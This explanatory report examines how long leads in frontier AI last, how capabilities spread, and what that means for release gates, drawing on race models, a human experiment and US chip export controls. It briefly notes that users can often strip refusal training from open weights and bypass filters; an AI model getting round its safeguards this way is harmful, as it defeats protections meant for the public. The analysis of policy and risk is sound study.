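# Racing for advantage in AI: how long leads last and what that means for release gates

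## What a lead in AI is and what a release gate does

Companies in the United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Both governments want their own side to lead, but they also worry about what the models can do, including hacking. Some developers and some governments therefore use a release gate, a rule that holds back a new model, or limits it to chosen users, until it meets a stated condition. A gate is risky for whoever adopts it, because rivals soon match frontier models (general-purpose models about as capable as the best that exist at the time) and may not have gates of their own.

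In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, launched Claude Mythos 5 for only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It reasoned that a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws could do serious damage in the wrong hands. That month the US government also ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). The order was made under export controls, which require a government licence before a good, software or technology goes to foreigners. By November, five months after the restricted launch, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, ran both models on simulated corporate networks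 and found that their hacking ability was about the same (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

### Three kinds of advantage

A technological lead means having better models than anyone else, as Anthropic claimed when it described Mythos 5 as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. Rankings measure such a lead badly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and ninth by mid-September. American companies had released newer models in between.

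A lead is better measured in time, by the lag in months between the first model to reach a level of capability and a follower's first model to match it. The lag depends on which follower is counted. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, traced what happened after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. The AI company DeepMind had a better model within 7 months, while an equally good open-source model, from Meta, took 23 months. The shorter lag will matter more to a company that fears its competitors, and the longer one to a government that fears misuse by anybody with enough computers.

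A lead in inputs is an advantage in the chips, money and skilled staff used to build a model. It seems to matter most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates the test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to their training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), release period and developer. Higher compute explained 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. The compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the field made compute only 7.5 times more effective. Below the frontier, technique mattered much more, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50. The balance between compute and technique may have shifted since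 March 2025, when the sample ends.

A developer can keep its lead in inputs, such as training compute, even as others gain each capability it reaches first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why. As chips become cheaper and algorithms improve, the same spending on training compute produces a better model. This lets more people afford any given level of performance, which the paper calls the "access effect". It also improves what each developer can get for a fixed budget, so the biggest spender moves ahead again, which the paper calls the "performance effect". The access effect can be fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The biggest spender's advantage shrinks where extra performance stops being useful.

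In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between rules that target the frontier, wherever it is at the time, and rules that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. A fixed capability gets cheaper to build every year, so a rule that targets it has to cover more and more people.

The remaining kind is a regulatory advantage. A country or a company has one if it keeps stricter rules than its rivals without losing firms, users or influence to them. Anthropic's other June release shows the difficulty on a small scale. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, open to everyone but with stronger safeguards (the filters, refusal training, monitoring and account bans that limit misuse). Most requests about biology or chemistry, and those that its filters flag as cybersecurity work, go to a weaker model instead.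 Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the filters also catch harmless requests. The company loses little by keeping the strict rule if biologists and security staff put up with it, but if they move to a competitor with looser filters, the company loses their business and the rule covers fewer people each month. Lag figures don't measure this, which is one reason why people argue about regulatory advantage with less evidence than they have for the other two kinds.

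### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A model's weights are the numerical values it learns in training. Users of a closed model don't get the weights; they send requests to the developer's service and get answers. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, though the term doesn't imply that anything else is available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers often call a release "open" when they share the weights but withhold other components, such as the training data.

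Because every request to a closed model passes through the developer's service, the developer can watch for misuse, ban an account, fix a filter that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer permanently loses these controls once it releases the weights. Copies sit on private machines where nobody can monitor them, and their owners can pass them on. The released weights still include refusal training, but users can often remove it with further training. AISI also acknowledges that open weights let users keep their data on their own systems, adapt the model to their own task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or switch off. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

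The developer of a closed model can correct a bad release decision a week after release, but with open weights the last useful time to act is before release. This is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes every step a developer takes before releasing a model.

### How a capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from those who had it first to others. It has six main routes.

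- Developers publish their methods and others rebuild the model, though leading companies now publish less: OpenAI described the design of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023.
- Staff change employers and take what they know with them, which Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 had become the main way for unpublished efficiency gains to travel.
- Training gets cheaper, until a follower with a modest budget can reach the old frontier unaided.
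- A follower trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, for which it needs only a user's access.
- Spies or criminals steal the weights.
- A developer that has the capability releases the weights to everyone.

These routes work side by side, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a simple way to combine them. Suppose each route *j* has a constant chance per year, λ<sub>j</sub>, of delivering an adequate substitute to somebody who wants one. That person takes whichever arrives first, so the chances add up and the expected wait is 1/Σλ<sub>j</sub> years. If two routes would each take two years on average, the expected wait with both open is one year. Closing one raises it to two years, but the person can still get a substitute through the other.

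A release gate closes only some of the routes by which followers catch up. It stops the developers it covers from releasing their models openly. It may also hamper distillation, since a follower can't train on the outputs of a model it can't access. It doesn't stop staff from changing jobs or the cost of training from falling.

### Four kinds of release gate

Release gates differ in who sets them, and that largely settles whom they bind and how easily they fall.

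A company can set a gate for itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, only to selected defenders, and said it hoped to offer such capabilities to all users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June it judged the new safeguards good enough and released Fable 5. Anthropic both set the condition and decided when it had been met. A company can make such decisions quickly and with good information, but it can also quickly drop the gate under pressure.

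The executive branch of a government can impose a gate by order, using powers it already has. The American order of June 2026 on foreign nationals is an example. An order needs no legislative vote and can take effect immediately, but a later order can reverse it, and it applies only to companies within the government's jurisdiction.

A legislature can write a release gate into statute. This takes longer, but it gives developers a rule they can read in advance and contest in court. A statute can also bind foreign companies that want to sell in the country. It is much harder to enforce against a foreign developer that posts model weights on a server abroad and doesn't seek customers in the country.

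Rivals can also agree on a gate, and this is the only kind designed to bind both sides of a race. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses one proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. AI companies would adopt "common limits", based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures for text prediction. The proposal is a borderline case because each company would commit individually, and the limit would apply to how capable a model may become, before its release is considered.

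### The central argument against strict gates

The case against a strict gate runs as follows.

1. Rivals reach the level of the leading model within months.
2. A gate binds only those under it, and some capable rivals are not under it.
3. A developer that may not release its model loses users, revenue and influence to one that may.
4. So a strict gate costs those under it their lead, without keeping the capability from the world.

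If the nearest rival without a gate is *L* months behind and a gate holds the leader's model for *G* months, the public gets the capability after *G* or *L* months, whichever is shorter. A gate shorter than the lag delays public access by its full length, and the leader still releases first, *L* − *G* months before the rival. A longer gate delays public access by *L* months and after that holds back only the leader. In July 2026 AISI put the lag of open-weight models in hacking at 4 to 7 months. At that lag, a one-year gate would delay public access by at most seven months.

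Premise 3 is weaker than it looks, because a company can keep using a model it isn't allowed to release, for instance to write its code or help with its research. A gate may therefore lose the company customers without reducing its technological lead. In that case, the "lead" in the conclusion is mostly a lead in the market.

Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to the capability. If well-funded attackers find a substitute sooner than ordinary defenders do, a gate can set the defenders back further than the attackers. Commey's baseline assumes that these attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, but nobody has measured either figure. Casual attackers have hardly any other route, so they gain a great deal from a public release. Each of the four release policies that Commey compares comes out best under some set of assumptions,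 so the analysis does not show that release is better.

Some supporters of gates accept the arithmetic but hold that *L* months are worth having. Toner, who expects indefinite restriction to fail, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. In Commey's terms, the interval helps only if defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Others reply that *L* is not fixed, because a gate may slow copying. Anthropic gave this reason for its filters against distillation, which it feared would spread near-frontier abilities without safeguards. Supporters could also deny premise 2, since rivals may have gates too, through their own governments or by agreement.

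The evidence on these points comes from nine cases, which bear on different steps.

| Case | Step it tests | What is at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models of a race in which safety costs speed | Premise 3 | When caution costs a developer the race |
| US chip export controls and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 | Premise 1 | Whether a lead in inputs keeps followers back |
| The lag of open-weight models | Premise 1 | How many months, and whether the number is falling |
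| Kimi K3 and distillation | Premise 1; the reply about copying | How much a follower owes to access to the leader's model |
| Claude Mythos and its open-weight match | Conclusion; the reply that months are worth having | What defenders gained from restricted access |
| The US government's hold on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Premises 2 and 3 | What an order costs the companies under it |
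| Company safety frameworks and OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Premise 3 | Whether a company can hold back a model and stay in front |
| Laws in the EU, the United States and China | Premise 2 | Which developers a statute reaches |
| The White House Accord and proposals to slow down together | Premise 2; the reply that rivals may have gates | Whether competitors will accept the same limits |

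## Models of a race in which safety costs speed

A developer loses ground by holding back a model only if caution takes time and a rival can use that time. Game theorists have modeled this formally, which lets them calculate how big a lead a developer needs to be careful without falling behind. Their results differ on whether it helps if rivals can watch each other and whether fear of a disaster slows anyone down, and both questions matter for release gates.

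### How much safety a lead buys

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the simplest of these models at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), later published in *AI & Society* (2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so by assumption each unit of safety lowers a team's speed by one unit. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

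A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is indifferent when

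*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses a level of care equal to Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1, because the follower would gain by overtaking if the leader were more careful, and the leader would run an unnecessary risk if it were less careful. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula, which describes a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own.

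Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.5. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it the same payoff, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the lead halves to 0.15, the leader's safety halves to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. If enmity halves instead, the leader can choose complete safety.

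So the room a leader has for caution shrinks in proportion to its lead, which is why short lags worry people who want developers to be careful. But we can't use the formula to work out how much safety a lead of so many months allows, because nobody has measured how much a given precaution slows development, or how much one AI company minds losing to another.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a rule that binds only the leader, but their model shows what such a rule would do. In an example with the lead still at 0.3 and enmity still at 0.6, a regulator sets a minimum level of safety.

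| Minimum safety | Who must obey | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | Leader only | Follower | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.8 | Leader only | Follower | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | Leader only | Follower | 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.8 | Both | Leader | 1 | 0% |

A moderate safety rule that binds only the leader is worse than no rule, because it lets the follower win by cutting corners. A very strict one lowers the risk, because the leader is then so slow that the follower can win while taking a fair amount of care. The leader is worse off in both cases. Even under the strictest rule its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.28, so it would not adopt such a rule voluntarily. A minimum safety level of 0.8 that binds both teams stops the follower from cutting corners to catch up, so the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

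The arithmetic fits the case against gates that bind only some developers, but the model treats building the AI and releasing it as the same event and gives the whole prize to whoever gets there first. A company that can still use an AI it is not allowed to release keeps part of the prize, so it loses less from a release gate than the table implies.

### More teams and more information

With more than two teams, the model also needs an upper limit on capability, μ. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more the outcome depends on skill rather than on skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues find that risk always falls as μ rises, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage.

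More teams usually mean more danger. With public capabilities, the best team's average lead over the next is μ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams, so the lead shrinks as teams are added. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 2, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster for two teams and 67% for five.

The exception is that adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut safety to gain speed, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. The effect is small and occurs only when skill largely decides the race.

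The three researchers were surprised that more information about capability can raise the risk of disaster. In the two-team example with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It is 33% if each team knows only its own and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has to choose its precautions for the average case, in which a little less safety rarely decides the race. Once the leader learns that a rival is close behind, it cuts its safety to stay ahead.

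The risk of disaster is always lowest when teams have no information, but either public or private information can be the more dangerous of the other two cases. With two teams and both *e* and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public information and 78% with private information.

AI companies today know a good deal about each other, because they can read benchmark scores, rankings and AISI's test reports within weeks of a release. The model implies that publishing such comparisons is dangerous, but it assumes that teams choose once and never see how a rival responds. Newer models without this restriction give different results about the effect of information.

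### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers won't slow down even if the possible disaster is very bad, because a disaster that hits everyone also hits the developer that waits.

Two players can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. It is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It turns out safe with probability π; otherwise both players lose *D*. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share *S* of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

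- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following, and leading is better once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π). Deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which depends on *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A player there deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more if its rival goes first.

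If *I* = 1, *D* = 10, π = 0.8 and the follower gets nothing, a player will race once *V* passes 1.25, although deployment isn't worthwhile until *V* reaches 3.75. Doubling *D* raises the deployment threshold to 6.25 but leaves the racing threshold at 1.25, so there is a wider range of *V* in which a player races even though deployment isn't worthwhile.

Players have more reason to race if each thinks itself the more careful one. Suppose a player gives its own AI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 75%. Its threshold for racing falls from 1.25 to 0.625, and a larger *D* now lowers it further. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of it.

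*D* cancels out only if the follower faces the same chance of disaster whether or not it waits, as it does when the rival is certain to deploy now. If one player's restraint led the other to hold back as well, even for a while, *D* would count in favour of waiting, because in Tan's set-up π rises with the time spent on safety research. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found stable cooperation when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. They modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. The two results are compatible, but Tan's assumption excludes the possibility that matters most to anyone proposing a gate, which is that the rival might wait too.

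The argument also depends on the follower being unable to share the prize. In the numerical example, if the follower gets 40% of the prize, both thresholds become 6.25 and the suicide region disappears. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize in advance and holding the player that deploys liable. Today's market is far from winner-takes-all, because followers reach the leader's level within months and find their own users. Tan's conclusion relies heavily on the guess that AGI would end this.

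### Slowing down when the rival can see it

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when two profit-seeking firms would stop without anyone forcing them.

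Both firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. While the leading firm advances, a disaster may strike that ends both firms' profits, and this risk doesn't fall as the technology improves. The risk ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither advances past the point where a little more progress no longer raises profits enough to justify the added risk. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see this and want to stop too.

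Firms may keep racing if they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, because a firm that stops falls behind while its unaware rival carries on. In one worked example, an endless race can be an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped. If firms learn sooner, both stop in every equilibrium.

Better monitoring can still do harm if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each suspects that its rival may never stop. The firms could stop together on an agreed date, or one could stop first and hope the other follows. Stopping first is safer if each firm can learn sooner whether its rival has stopped. But each firm then also has more reason to continue past the agreed date until it has checked that the other stopped.

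In the paper's example, each firm thinks there is about a one in twelve chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. The firms no longer stop together once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units of time, and stopping first is worthwhile only below about 0.56. Between those values, both firms race until the disaster happens. Partial transparency is therefore worse than either very little or a great deal, at least for firms that trust each other this little.

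These results also assume that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that stays at the level the technology has reached, even after firms stop. In that case, uniformly higher danger prolongs the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less future profit to protect.

A later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms choose any speed up to 1 and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the best model stays within what safety research can handle, and a growing danger once it goes beyond that. Firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

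A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. What happens depends on how dangerous racing is, which the two economists sum up in one number, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are possible equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.

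With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level at the edge of safety each get 0.4 per unit of initial profit if both pace and about 0.345 if both race, so both prefer to pace. But if a firm has a small lead and its rival always races, it gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep a race going if both firms expect one.

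Greater danger therefore favours restraint in this model, the reverse of Tan's result. A firm that slows down can change what its rival does next, and the rival also has future profits to lose. The middle case probably describes Hassabis and Amodei best, if they meant what they said, because each would slow down with the others but not alone.

The same paper accounts for hidden progress by assuming that outsiders see a model only when its developer deploys it, some time *L* after building it. A firm that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement can then race for *L* before its rival notices, and builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* that the rival can't win back. When danger is in the middle range, and stays below the upper boundary however far the technology advances, pacing survives only if *L* is short enough.

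The longest workable lag increases with the hazard that models pose once they pass the edge of safety. For the same values of α, β and *g*, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard past that edge, it is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at 0.9. No lag is short enough when the hazard is below 0.5, and any lag works when it is above 1.

A release gate lengthens the time between building a model and deploying it, so unless someone reports what the developer has built, it gives rivals more reason to suspect a hidden lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators follow their internal work, and name METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier models. With that kind of disclosure, a gate need not hide the developer's progress. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it also announced what the model could do, so its rivals at least knew what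 it had.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but these later results mostly suggest the opposite. If firms choose only once, learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. Firms that choose repeatedly can hold back as long as their rivals do, and race if a rival stops holding back. AI companies release several models a year and react to each other's releases, so the later results seem to apply to them better.

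Unlike the models above, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the effect of racing in months. Under its assumed figures, three racing companies finish in 18 months a stretch of development that would take 69 months under a common rule.

### People playing the race

Equilibrium models describe players who calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had real people play an idealised AI race for money. They recruited players online, paired them and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

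In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

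A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round game with the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect fewer than 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against someone who always chose Safe would win the entire prize at a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 units. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a small sacrifice of safety can win the whole prize, so each player has a reason to abandon mutual caution even when both would do much worse if neither were cautious.

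People chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% at both 60% and 90%. The two researchers had preregistered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the data didn't support it. A player's taste for gambling, which they tested beforehand, didn't predict Unsafe choices either. They added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two.

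The finding in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 57% of the time when one step further behind.

This result is fragile, and the paper's title claims more than the data can support. The result is barely significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. It also applies to only one situation. After players had themselves chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. In a simpler analysis of all situations together, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

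The rival's last move was a much better predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player who had chosen Safe and was in an average position had about 83% higher odds of switching to Unsafe, enough to raise an even chance to 65%. This held in every version of the main analysis. It is still a correlation, as Fernández Domingos and Han say, because each choice depends on everything earlier in the game.

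So the players mostly responded to recklessness with recklessness, which resembles the conditional strategies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* more than a race that nobody can influence. This also suggests that a visible gate might make a rival less reckless. But AI companies are in a very different position from players in an online game. The players were strangers competing for £2, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. If an AI company cuts corners, much of the harm may fall on people outside the race, so the company would have less reason to be careful than these players did.

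### Where competition rewards safety

These models and the experiment all assume that the safer choice is slower, which is doubtful for some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which competition makes firms more careful.

In Tsoy's model, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for further safety training. An agency's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*<sup>β</sup>, where *n* is the effective amount of safety data behind its model, *b* measures how much accidents cost, and β (unrelated to the β above) measures how quickly training reduces accidents. More safety data means fewer accidents and lower costs,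 and an agency with lower costs can take business from its competitors.

Part of each agency's gain is therefore a loss to the others, so competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The provider, by contrast, may spend too little, because it bargains with each agency over the access fee and captures only part of the benefit of its own safety work. A legal minimum raises safety in the model, but a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

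Tsoy shows that competition can reward care if the firm that causes an accident bears the consequences and the remedy doesn't make the product worse. This doesn't show that safety involves no trade-off, because Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful and doesn't model a race against time. The analysis covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic ones.

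Release gates mostly fail both conditions. A gate keeps a product from people who would pay for it. The filters on Claude Fable 5 are a milder case, since they only make the product worse for some users, such as biologists. The benefit goes largely to outsiders. A hospital that avoids a network attack because a developer withheld a model is often not that developer's customer, and pays it nothing for the delay. Developers may still hold a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

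## Chip export controls and DeepSeek-R1

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its lead over China in AI by denying Chinese companies the best chips. These export controls don't restrict model releases, but if they slow rivals down, they also make a release gate easier to keep, because a rival without a gate takes longer to catch up. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts thought in 2022 that American technology was at least three years ahead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 four months after OpenAI had released the first version, using chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the American limits.

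### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the controls. Its October 2022 rule required a licence to export to China any chip that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, and BIS would normally refuse the licence. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training large models. It also restricted the machines China would need to make such chips itself. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Chinese companies could buy it legally until October 2023, when BIS stopped using link speed as a criterion.

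BIS now measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The main limit in 2023 was 4,800, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to stay below it.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Exports to China |
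|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | Normally refused from October 2022; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| H800 | 15,832, but slower links | Legal until October 2023, then as for the H100 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Legal until April 2025; under licence since August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832, with more memory than the H100 | Normally refused at first; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B300 | Above 21,000 | Normally refused |

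In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much wider rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. Nvidia had opposed the rule, and Kharon reported that BIS now agreed with the industry that it would have stifled innovation.

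In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second now get case-by-case review. The seller must certify that the exports won't delay American orders and that China gets at most half as many units of the product as American customers do. An independent American laboratory must test samples.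 The easier treatment applies only to users in China, so a Chinese company might be allowed H200s for a data centre in Beijing, but BIS would normally refuse it the same chips for one in Malaysia.

Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That is about 430 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the model behind R1. Tencent got approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, though both are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. But the records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported in September that the licensed chips still weren't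 being shipped. An American licence doesn't guarantee a sale, since Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025.

These rules left a gap because a Chinese company could rent a chip in another country and use it over the internet without importing anything. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that physical export controls don't cover this. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule to close the gap, and it took effect that week.

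The new rule requires licences for chips going to data centres that could give substantial computing power to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. These companies may use at most 12 million TPP at one data centre, or across linked ones, unless BIS approves more (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). That equals about 760 H200s, or a little over a third of the processing power of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained R1's base model. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, because the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the licences (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

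The controls also depend on relations with Beijing, so a lead that rests on executive orders can shrink because a president wants a trade deal. Critics had faulted the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But about a week later Beijing extended its own pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays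 long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

### What DeepSeek reproduced

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December. It was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and it was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. It didn't publish the method. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

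DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. In the company's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. It was almost as good as o1 at competitive programming, and scored 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, against o1's 75.7%.

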